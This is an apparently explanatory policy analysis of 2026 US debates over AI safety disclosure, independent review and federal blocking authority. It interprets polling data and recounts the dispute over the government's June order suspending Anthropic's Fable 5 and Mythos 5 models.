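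Anthropic (2026) would likewise have companies publish summaries for each of the four catastrophic risks it covers. It sets the clearest standard for how much the public should learn. A reader of the public risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information. The reports would also cover models used internally that are substantially riskier than those on sale, information that California keeps confidential. Companies could redact the reports to protect trade secrets, comply with the law, or withhold details that would materially compromise public safety, model security or national security. An outside evaluator would see the full version and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate.

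Anthropic would require a company to publish a system card for a new model only if the model was materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than any the company had already deployed, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. The company itself would initially judge whether either condition was met.

### The arguments about disclosure

Without published results, companies judge their own safety tests in private. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's blueprint, argues that comparable published reports let researchers, governments and competitors scrutinise how a company evaluated a model and what it decided. For example, if a company reports that its model can't plan a cyberattack, a specialist reading the test methods may notice that the testers gave the model no tools. Khan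 also thinks Congress could set up disclosure sooner than any other part of the blueprint, because companies' existing reports, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already provide templates.

Comparing companies is harder. A hospital choosing between two models would like to know which is safer, but under SB 53 each developer reports on tests from its own framework, so the model with the better result may have been given an easier test. Khan proposes a fixed list of what every report must contain and in how much detail. That would make omissions easier to spot, but scores would be comparable only if companies also ran the same tests.

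A company that publishes its test results is also easier to hold to account for a danger than one that has said nothing publicly about it, because others can later prove its claims false. California's attorney general can seek penalties for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and customers or journalists can compare a reassuring summary with a later accident.

The most familiar objection is that a detailed report might reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as how a company trains its models or gets the best performance out of them. The company can remove such details, but a second objection is that it decides for itself what to remove. Khan calls the grounds for redaction in OpenAI's blueprint, which resemble those in the state laws, "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan would have developers give a regulator a complete, confidential copy, and would appoint someone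 to settle disputes over redactions. This seems a sufficient answer on trade secrets, though the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a bad redaction.

The cost of compliance is a weaker objection to disclosure than to most other rules. The largest developers already write system cards, and one document can satisfy both California and New York because their laws are so similar. Khan worries that the audits and government evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint would make it costly for startups to enter the frontier tier, but summarizing tests a company has already run should cost far less. The objection is stronger against the House draft, which has a $50 million threshold, than against the state laws.

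Selective testing is a more serious problem, because a duty to publish could make it worse. A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Lawmakers can list the dangers that every company must test for, as Anthropic proposes, and they can also prohibit misleading statements. But a company that runs a weak test and truthfully reports that it found nothing may have broken neither rule, and outsiders would have little chance of detecting the weakness from a short summary. The record-keeping duty dropped from the original RAISE bill would have helped with this.

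Some supporters of regulation object instead that disclosure is too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls "mere transparency" insufficient, and Anthropic agrees that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. Under SB 53, a company can publish an alarming result and still release the model, provided that it follows its own framework. This is a reason to add other rules to disclosure, but it doesn't justify keeping the results secret.

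### A result about biological weapons

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help with making a biological weapon. In its tests, people with no laboratory training complete steps towards making a dangerous virus with the model, while a similar group using only a search engine fails. What should the company tell the public?

A company could publish only a test's conclusion, or add how many people took part, how long they had and how large the difference was. It could also publish the exact steps and the model's answers. An outside scientist needs the conclusion and the study design to judge whether the danger is real, and neither contains any instructions. The exact steps would show an attacker where the model is most useful, and the model's answers might themselves be instructions. The risk of revealing dangerous details is therefore a decisive objection to publishing everything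 but a fairly weak one to publishing a good summary. Companies already disclose conclusions of this kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in 2025 that several had reported updated risks of their models enabling biological threats.

Publishing even the conclusion carries some risk, because malicious people can learn from it which model is worth attacking, and safeguards can fail. According to the Center for AI Safety, the government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June reportedly followed a warning from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past its safeguards to cyber abilities it was not supposed to provide. But attackers can try out a released model for themselves, while doctors, health agencies and the company's customers mostly can't run such a study. Withholding the conclusion would probably leave the public less informed without doing much to hinder a determined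 attacker.

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the company would have to summarise this result at or before release if the model's help was "expert-level" and could foreseeably contribute to mass casualties. Information already available in similar form from sources other than an AI model wouldn't count. The House draft has a lower bar, covering any weapons assistance "that is not publicly available". In each case the company could redact the steps and answers on public safety grounds. It could perhaps also reduce the rest to a sentence stating that the model had crossed a threshold and new safeguards were in place. A reader would then know that a danger existed, but not how large it was or how well the safeguards had worked.

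If the company decided that the model was too dangerous to sell and kept it for its own researchers, California would only require the company to send the state a confidential summary. Under Anthropic's framework, a public risk report would cover such a model.

In a careless study of the same model, volunteers might get only one afternoon, and the results might show no difference between the groups. A summary stating that the model offered no significant help would then be true. To recognize the study's weakness, a reader would need details that are safe to publish, such as the time allowed and the number of people. Anthropic's framework is the only one of the four that explicitly calls for a summary of testing methods.

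In Verasight's poll, 48% of respondents were very concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, and 39% were somewhat concerned. But Verasight didn't ask whether companies should release safety-test results about this risk in full, in summary or only to the government, and a person concerned about such weapons could favor any of the three.

### The federal testing centre stops publishing

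The federal government had been publishing some of its own test results through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models in cooperation with their developers. A few days before Verasight's survey, Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the executive order of 2 June. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this account to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which was based on unnamed sources. The executive order came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

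Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June that asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's published work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe systems. He accepted that national security required some secrecy. The executive order had already provided for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

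The US centre for AI safety is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre was still not publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The report contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test vehicles and share the data with the public. The administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for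 them, despite a September agreement between the two.

Verasight asked only about a duty on companies, so its results don't show whether people would want the government to publish too. Company disclosure matters more when the centre doesn't publish its results, because outsiders have one fewer independent set to compare with a company's own. The House draft might not restore their publication. It would let the centre publish periodic summaries of audit findings across companies, but the centre would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had shared with it.

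## Independent review before release

Independent review was as popular as disclosure. In Verasight's poll, 89% of adults supported it, and 53% did so strongly. Support reached 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans, and it rose with age.

| Age | Strongly support | Support | Total support | Total opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 45% | 39% | 84% | 16% |
| 30–49 | 51% | 35% | 86% | 14% |
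| 50–64 | 54% | 37% | 91% | 9% |
| 65 and over | 60% | 34% | 94% | 6% |

The figures are almost the same as those for disclosure. Strong support for the two rules differs by no more than three points in any age group. Many respondents were probably judging one idea, that someone should check what AI companies do, rather than two separate policies. The 89% is good evidence of support for that idea, but weaker evidence that people want outside evaluators in particular to do the checking.

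### Four kinds of check

People use "testing", "review" and "audit" loosely, and the words can refer to four quite different activities.

A company can test its own model. Its staff know the model best and can start testing before it is finished, but a bad result costs their employer money.

A company can also hire an outside evaluator, who may repeat the company's tests, try new ones and dispute its conclusions. The evaluator has less reason than the company to play down a danger, but sees only what the company provides and may want more work from it.

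A government body can do the testing instead. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Trump administration, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, leads the evaluations. Government testers don't depend on a company's fees, and they may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that nobody outside government knows. But they answer to politicians, who may have reasons to favour one company over another.

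Finally, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules. GBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported that in July the Massachusetts Senate took up a bill to create a commission that would consider, among other things, the hiring of third-party auditors for this purpose. Suppose a company promises to spend ten days testing whether each model can help someone make biological weapons. An auditor can confirm that the company spent the ten days without judging whether ten days is enough. A company with lax rules could therefore pass such an audit while selling a dangerous model.

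Verasight's item was about outside evaluators examining the system itself, and it did not specify who would choose or pay them. A government laboratory is arguably a third party too, so some respondents may have pictured one. But the 89% does not establish support for government testing, and it is even weaker evidence of support for auditing whether a company kept its promises.

### Review and approval

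If review is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can decline it. A mandatory rule removes that choice but, like disclosure, doesn't by itself keep a dangerous model off the market. A stricter rule would require the model to pass before release, as a new drug must before a company can sell it. Someone would then have to set a pass mark, and someone would need the legal power to stop a release. Verasight treated that power as a separate policy.

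The rule that 89% supported was mandatory but set no passing standard. Such a rule can still change what companies do, because a bad report may frighten customers, attract lawsuits or persuade politicians to act, but only if other people see it.

Pollsters don't always distinguish review from approval. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the survey firm Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters how the federal government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a required safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose neither. But the FDA decides whether a medicine can go on sale, so the first option could also mean approval. The results show that few Republican voters rejected both ideas, but they give little evidence of which one voters preferred.

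### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator isn't really independent if it can't examine the model, depends on the company's money, or has signed a strict secrecy agreement. Anthropic's June framework addresses all three problems.

The evaluator would get the full, unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions about the models and their safeguards. Access to the models matters because safeguards can hide what a model can do. Someone testing only the public version may see it refuse to discuss a virus without learning how it would help an attacker who got past the refusal. But a version without safeguards would be valuable to thieves, so Anthropic would also require evaluators who handle one to protect it as carefully as the danger requires.

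The framework is less firm about money. It would bar an evaluator from having "a financial interest in the developer" and would rule out major conflicts of interest among reviewers. But the developer would still engage the evaluator, and the framework doesn't clearly forbid the developer from paying for the review. A small firm that earns most of its income from one AI company has a strong reason to please that company, even if the firm owns no shares in it. Anthropic suggests government money or a common industry fund, disclosure of evaluators' income and shareholdings, and a waiting period between jobs. It offers the common fund and the waiting period only as possibilities, so a legislature could adopt the rest of the framework without solving the problem.

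The evaluator would have to publish a review of the company's latest risk report. The review would cover whether the report contained enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Evaluators would have to keep trade secrets and national-security information confidential, but should otherwise generally be free to publish what they want, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review. This freedom is especially important under a rule with no pass mark, because a critical review would have little effect unless people read it.

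Companies may also engage in "evaluator shopping", choosing whichever evaluator is least demanding. Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign the best ones to companies at random. Rating evaluators on their reasoning is wiser than rating them on the number of dangers they find, which would reward false alarms. Random assignment would also reduce the financial incentive to be lenient, because companies couldn't reward lenient evaluators by choosing them again.

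Anthropic's version would require companies to engage an evaluator "regularly", beginning within six months of the law's enactment, but not before each release, so a company could release a new model between reviews. Verasight's respondents supported a review "before deployment", which would catch a problem earlier but give the evaluator less time to look for it.

### Scarce evaluators, delay and small companies

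The most immediate objection is that there aren't enough qualified people to do the reviews. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. It proposes that governments set standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and fund new evaluation organisations. Government testers could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators.

The shortage of evaluators is less serious if a law covers only the largest developers, because a handful of companies don't need hundreds of evaluators. A legal duty would also create paid work, which should draw people into the field. But scarcity weakens the other safeguards. Random assignment does little when there are only two or three evaluators to choose from, and a regulator will hesitate to disqualify one it can't replace. The shortage is a good reason to phase the rule in and build up government testing in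 the meantime, but not to rely on companies' own tests indefinitely.

Delay is harder to dismiss because its effect depends on details that Verasight's question left out. If a company releases a major model every three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of the interval, while a 90-day review lasts until the next model is ready. Some in the industry warn that safety rules could slow development and help China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. A legislature could reduce the delay by setting a deadline for evaluators, letting them start while the company is still testing, and exempting minor updates. Most of the remaining delay would then affect models much more capable than their predecessors, for which a few weeks' caution is easiest to justify. However, an evaluator with a short deadline may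 miss something.

Review could also favour large companies. A $5 million review would take 1% of the annual revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Size thresholds like Anthropic's would protect most startups. The burden would then be heaviest for companies just above the threshold, which could be the best placed to challenge the leaders.

In Verasight's poll, 43% said that AI companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, by favouring "established players" and blocking competition. No more than 12% of the sample opposed independent review, so even if all of them shared this suspicion, at least 31% of the sample held it and still supported review. They may have seen outside evaluators as a check on the companies, or they may not have connected the two questions.

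### Comparable polls

In 2026, several organisations asked different groups different questions about testing or review, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Sponsor | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 750 Republican voters, 8–10 May | Independent testing required by law, voluntary company tests, or no testing standards | 71%, 17% and 12% |
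| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The same voters | Required third-party security audits | 85% to 7%, 8% unsure |
| Institute for Family Studies | 1,000 Americans, 7 May | The White House's proposal to vet AI for safety | 82% to 4%, 14% neutral |
| Program for Public Consultation | 19,564 adults in battleground states and districts, 27 May–25 June | A government-designed test for AI that makes important decisions about people | 71–85% in favour, depending on the place |
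| Anthropic | 1,264 Massachusetts voters, 23 June–1 July | A state package of safety duties for the largest AI companies | 75% to 13%, 12% no answer |

The closest match to Verasight's item is the Americans for Responsible Innovation question about audits. It found 85% support, or 92% among voters who gave an opinion, with a margin of error of 4 points. The 85% is close to the 87% that Verasight found among Republicans. When the same voters had to choose between independent testing required by law, voluntary testing by the companies, and no standards, 71% chose the first. That figure may understate support for mandatory testing in general, because voters who wanted the law to require companies to test their own models had no option to pick.

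Americans for Responsible Innovation had an interest in finding high support. In the same week that it released the poll, it urged the White House to make testing of frontier models mandatory, as Rocco reported for the group in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. The questionnaire began with the danger of terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI. Before reaching either question about independent checks, voters were also told that Trump was considering government testing and had called for safeguards. The president's apparent approval probably gave Republicans a reason to say yes.

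The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* gives some idea of how much the president's name matters. The institute, which had used its polling to campaign against federal efforts to block state AI laws, ran the survey with YouGov. The headline ratio compares the 82% in support with the 4% opposed and leaves out the 14% who were neutral. Support was 90% among Trump voters and 79% among Harris voters. The two groups were equally supportive when the institute asked about testing for national security and family well-being without presenting it as White House policy. Overall, 88% wanted evaluations for national security and 87% for effects on children and families. Because these were different questions rather than two versions of one, the results can't isolate the effect of Trump's name, but they fit the idea that his name widened the gap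 between the two groups.

The MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) is a weaker comparison than its subject suggests, because neither the package it described nor any of the nine separate measures voters judged included outside review. The package would make the largest companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties for failing to comply. The two closest measures, each supported by 85% of voters, would make companies check regularly whether their systems could cause very serious harm and check whether their safety steps worked.

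Those two results still help interpret Verasight's 89%. People support companies' checks on themselves about as readily as checks by outsiders when asked about each separately, but they favor outsiders when they have to choose. In Massachusetts, 72% wanted the attorney general or a separate state agency to be mainly responsible for enforcing AI safety rules, while 13% thought companies should mostly enforce their own. An earlier national Gallup survey also found that 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

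Anthropic's sponsorship is a reason for caution because the company supports state regulation, but MassINC published the full questions. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* describes the package as one that state lawmakers were considering. Senate Democrats did not release their proposals until 16 July, more than two weeks after fieldwork ended, according to Agency Checklists' *Poll Finds Strong Support for AI Safety Rules* (2026). The 75% support was therefore for MassINC's description, not the Senate's text. GBH reported average support for the nine measures as 56%, but that was the share who strongly supported fines, the least popular measure. Average total support was about 86%.

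### What people say after reading both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation is known for letting people read opposing arguments before they answer, but it didn't do so in its battleground surveys. Its *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) contains the questions, which respondents answered by choosing "favor" or "oppose". The testing question covered programs that decide matters such as loans, hiring and insurance claims. The Washington Examiner described the policy as a test to ensure that "AI models are safe", which makes it sound closer to the rule in Verasight's poll than it was.

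The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports support between 71% and 85% across 11 states and 28 congressional districts. Much of that spread could be chance, because the margin of error was as high as 7.6 points in some places. The series also can't show how often the two parties agree on policy in general because, according to the Program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the researchers picked policies that Republicans and Democrats had both supported in earlier, longer surveys.

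In one of those longer surveys, 79% backed a government test for AI programs after reading both sides. Its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described a proposal under which the government or an approved third party would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in turn, and rated how convincing each one was. They then scored the proposal from 0 to 10 before saying whether they favoured or opposed it.

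Sixty per cent of respondents found it a convincing objection that excessive caution would hurt innovation, and 64% that companies could deal with risks faster than the government. The most persuasive objection, at 69%, was that federal officials would gain too much power and could build their own political bias into the tests. That worry applies less to Verasight's rule, under which outsiders do the reviewing, though someone would still have to decide who counted as qualified.

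The arguments in favour did better than the objections, especially in how strongly they convinced people. Between 33% and 47% of respondents found each argument in favour very convincing, compared with 19% to 25% for each objection. 84% were convinced to some degree that caution was better than "cleaning up a huge mess later", even if it slowed some innovation. Most people evidently found both sides persuasive and were still in favour. A question like Verasight's can't show this, because people who have weighed the objections and people who have never heard them can both answer "support".

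Some of the support was lukewarm. On a 0-to-10 scale, 70% scored the proposal 6 or higher, while 15% chose 5, which the questionnaire labelled "just tolerable". Since 79% favoured it in the end, at least nine percentage points of that support came from people who rated the proposal no better than tolerable. Support was also lower among independents (63%) than among Republicans (84%) or Democrats (81%).

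In February 2026 the researchers asked 2,509 adults nationwide about a similar proposal without presenting any arguments, and 78% were in favour. The one-point difference from 2025 is well within the margin of error, so reading both sides seems to have made little difference to overall support. The two surveys used different people and somewhat different wording, and only a random split within one survey could settle whether the arguments had an effect. Still, the result suggests that support for testing everyday AI programs does not collapse once people hear the case against it.

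### Review in policy

In the spring of 2026, the White House seemed to be moving towards a mandatory rule. According to the Institute for Family Studies, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said AI models should be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation both ran their polls in early May, while officials were still discussing the idea.

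The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June made review voluntary. Companies could submit their models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had provided for 90 days. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. The final order also expressly barred its use to create any licensing or permit requirement for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

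Like Verasight's question, the order provides for review before release, but the government would conduct it, and only if the company agrees. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred mandatory review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In July, members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills that would require testing before release, and the administration was reportedly considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers (Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)).

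Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that if the framework for these voluntary reviews stayed unpublished, companies the White House hadn't briefed would have to decide whether to take part in a process they couldn't read about. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework.

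Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An annual audit differs from a review before release because a company may release several models between audits.

A voluntary agreement may bring in outside auditors sooner. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters named the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. All six will be looking for auditors at the same time, in a field that Anthropic described in June as not yet mature.

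## Federal power to block a release, and who should have the final say

A company could still release an AI system after disclosure or independent review revealed a danger. Blocking authority would let the federal government stop the release. In Verasight's poll, 81% of adults supported that power and 19% opposed it. Strong supporters made up 45% of the sample. Support was 83% among Democrats and 80% among Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error.

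Support for letting the federal government block a release was lower than for the other two rules, mainly because older people were warier of it. Among people aged 65 and over, 96% supported disclosure and 84% supported blocking authority. Among those under 30, the gap was only three points, 83% to 80%. In a later question, young adults were also the most willing to let the government have the final say in a disagreement with an AI company.

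### "If it is found to pose a risk"

The poll asked about letting the government block a system's release only if the system "is found to pose a risk", but didn't specify who would decide that. It could be the company's own testers, an outside evaluator, a government laboratory, an intelligence agency or a judge. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile government plans to misuse a model, but nobody outside the agency can check its reasoning. A judge has to hear the company's side, but may take months to understand the tests.

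The question also leaves open the kind and size of the risk. A model that writes more convincing scam emails than the last one poses a risk, as does almost any useful tool that criminals can buy, but few supporters of blocking authority would want the federal government to ban it. A model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon also poses a risk. Respondents who had only the second model in mind gave the same answer as those who would ban both.

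The question doesn't mention an appeal either. If an agency wrongly held a model back for three months, the company might permanently lose customers to a rival, and everyone else would miss out on the model's potential benefits during that time. Some supporters may have assumed that a company could go to court, while others may not have thought about it.

The condition also makes the power sound safer than it could be in practice. It describes a case in which somebody has already found a risk, which naturally suggests that the government is right. Real officials have to decide on incomplete evidence, and the hard cases are the ones where the company insists they are wrong. One such case arose in the country six days before Verasight began its fieldwork.

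### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. US and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

The government then learned of a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. The company asked what the concern was, since the Commerce Department's own testing hadn't revealed a significant one. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order requiring it to get a special licence before distributing either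 model abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals, including those it employed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public notice or comment, that it now needs a licence to export something. Under the same rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

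Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that parts of the order fit the law badly. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order restricted foreign nationals from every country and named no military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

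The deeper doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A user receives answers but never the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that having potential access to technology doesn't amount to a release of it. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them, which makes access nearly as good as a copy. Harvard Law Review finds that argument hard to reconcile with the treatment of ordinary software, because a finished program isn't a "deemed export" even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

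Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more generous to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He considered the authority at least plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it considered necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered software used that way. The order was also the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

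#### Two accounts

The administration blamed Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, who had recently left as White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness and that Amodei had refused. A senior official cited the company's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call included no details, only the demand to pull Fable 5, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

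The two sides also disagreed about the danger, which Sacks described as grave. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said other public models could already do what it exposed. The company argued that because no safeguards are perfect, applying the same standard to everyone would prevent all frontier developers from releasing anything new.

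The published evidence on the danger mostly supports Anthropic. Several officials told the New York Times that the document behind the complaint was misleading and that OpenAI's leading model had the same capabilities. Anthropic later reported that government researchers had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and found both extremely strong, though this is the company's description of their view. It is harder to establish who refused what on the phone, because the accounts come from unnamed people on each side.

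#### How it ended

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

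In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help with standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promised officials earlier access to the company's most significant new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. The administration had made review before release voluntary only ten days before the order. After the dispute, it had firm promises of early access from one company but no new law.

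Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in the same week as the partial reprieve, reportedly because the government asked it to.

#### Whether the order met the poll's condition

The June order fit the literal wording of the survey question, since somebody had found a risk and the government acted on it. But everything the question left unspecified was disputed in June. Researchers at another company had reported the problem, and a cabinet secretary decided what to do about it. The order didn't explain the danger, and officials disagreed about how large it was. Anthropic could negotiate or sue, but it had no quick, independent appeal.

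Verasight's survey asked about blocking a release, but the order applied to Fable 5 after it had been on sale for three days. Withdrawing a product that people already depend on does more immediate damage than delaying one they have never had, so someone might well support a federal power to block releases but have doubts about a power to withdraw products.

Verasight polled respondents while both models were offline, but none of the published questions covered whether the order was justified. Supporting the government's power to block a release doesn't necessarily mean supporting this order. Anthropic, for example, wants the government to be able to block unsafe systems under a fair and transparent legal process, but it objected to this order because the order followed no such process.

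### The questions on final say, trust and motives

Later in the questionnaire, three questions asked how people saw the government and the companies.

| What Verasight asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who should generally have the final say in AI safety disputes | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Whom people trust more to determine whether "the model" is safe | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough with the situation 56% |
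| What AI companies' own proposals for regulation are mainly designed to do | Benefit the companies 43%, protect the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |

Similar shares of Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) wanted the government to have the final say. The figure for the whole sample was 49%, so support must have been lower among people in neither party, at about 42% if each of the three groups made up a third of the sample. Support varied more by age than by party, with 58% of adults under 30 choosing the government, compared with 44% or 45% of those between 30 and 64.

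The wording may have helped the companies a little. The answer in their favour included a reason, that they understand the technology better than regulators do, while the answer in the government's favour included no reason and mentioned that companies might disagree.

The trust question is harder to interpret because the published questionnaire appears to omit text that respondents read first. The question refers to "the model", and its third answer mentions "the situation", so respondents had presumably just read a description of the dispute over Fable 5. That description could have shifted answers considerably, toward the government if it stressed national security or toward Anthropic if it mentioned that rival models had similar abilities. Until the text is public, the two-to-one lead for the government is weak evidence.

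It is also the only one of the three results that seems to have differed by party. Republicans trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%. Verasight didn't publish a figure for Democrats, though it reported that they also leaned towards the government. If Republicans were a third of the sample, everyone else favored the government by only about 26% to 17%. That difference isn't surprising, since the question was about a Republican administration and a company that the president had called "radical left" in February. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers to the questions about blocking authority and the final say, which mentioned neither Trump nor Anthropic.

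Verasight published no party split on motives. Hardly any respondents took the companies' proposals at face value, but a third had no view, and the question didn't describe any proposal. Such suspicion got some support in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a leading House bill and might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. The article is an opinion piece, but its complaint is close to the one 43% of respondents endorsed in June.

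### Whether 81% and 49% conflict

More than four in five people wanted the government to be able to block a risky system, but only half wanted it to have the final say in a dispute. At least 32% of the sample therefore supported the power to block without choosing the government to have the final say. At most 15% sided with the companies, so at least 17% supported the power to block but weren't sure who should have the final say.

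Most of the gap could come from the different answer choices. The blocking question had no "not sure" option, which by itself raises support, while more than a third of respondents chose "not sure" when asked who should have the final say. Among those who picked a side on that question, 77% (49 ÷ 64) chose the government. That is close to the 81% on the blocking question, but the comparison assumes that unsure respondents would have split the same way as everyone else.

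The two questions also describe different situations. In one, someone has found a risk, while in the other, the government and a company are in a dispute that may be about whether the risk exists. A person can reasonably want officials to act on an established danger without wanting them to have the final say in every dispute over whether there is one.

Having the power to block a release is also different from having the final say. A health inspector can close a restaurant, but the owner can ask a court to reopen it. Anyone who wanted AI to work like that would probably have supported blocking authority, but would have had trouble answering the question about the final say, which offered the government, the companies or "not sure" and didn't mention courts or independent experts. Some of the 35% may have had a clear opinion that wasn't among the options.

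So the answers are compatible, and the poll can't show how much each explanation contributes. But the 81% is not evidence that four in five Americans want the government to have the final say.

### Trust in the government and in AI companies

Someone who trusts neither the government nor AI companies can still prefer the government. Verasight asked respondents to compare the two in its questions about both trust and the final say. Even if two-thirds of adults distrusted the government to regulate AI, half could still want it to have the final say over the companies.

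Other polls from the same summer made similar comparisons, and respondents favored government over companies in each. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by more than two to one, and Massachusetts voters preferred state enforcement to self-enforcement by more than five to one. The larger margin in Massachusetts may reflect greater confidence in state officials than in federal ones, the state's more Democratic electorate, or the question's focus on enforcing rules rather than writing them.

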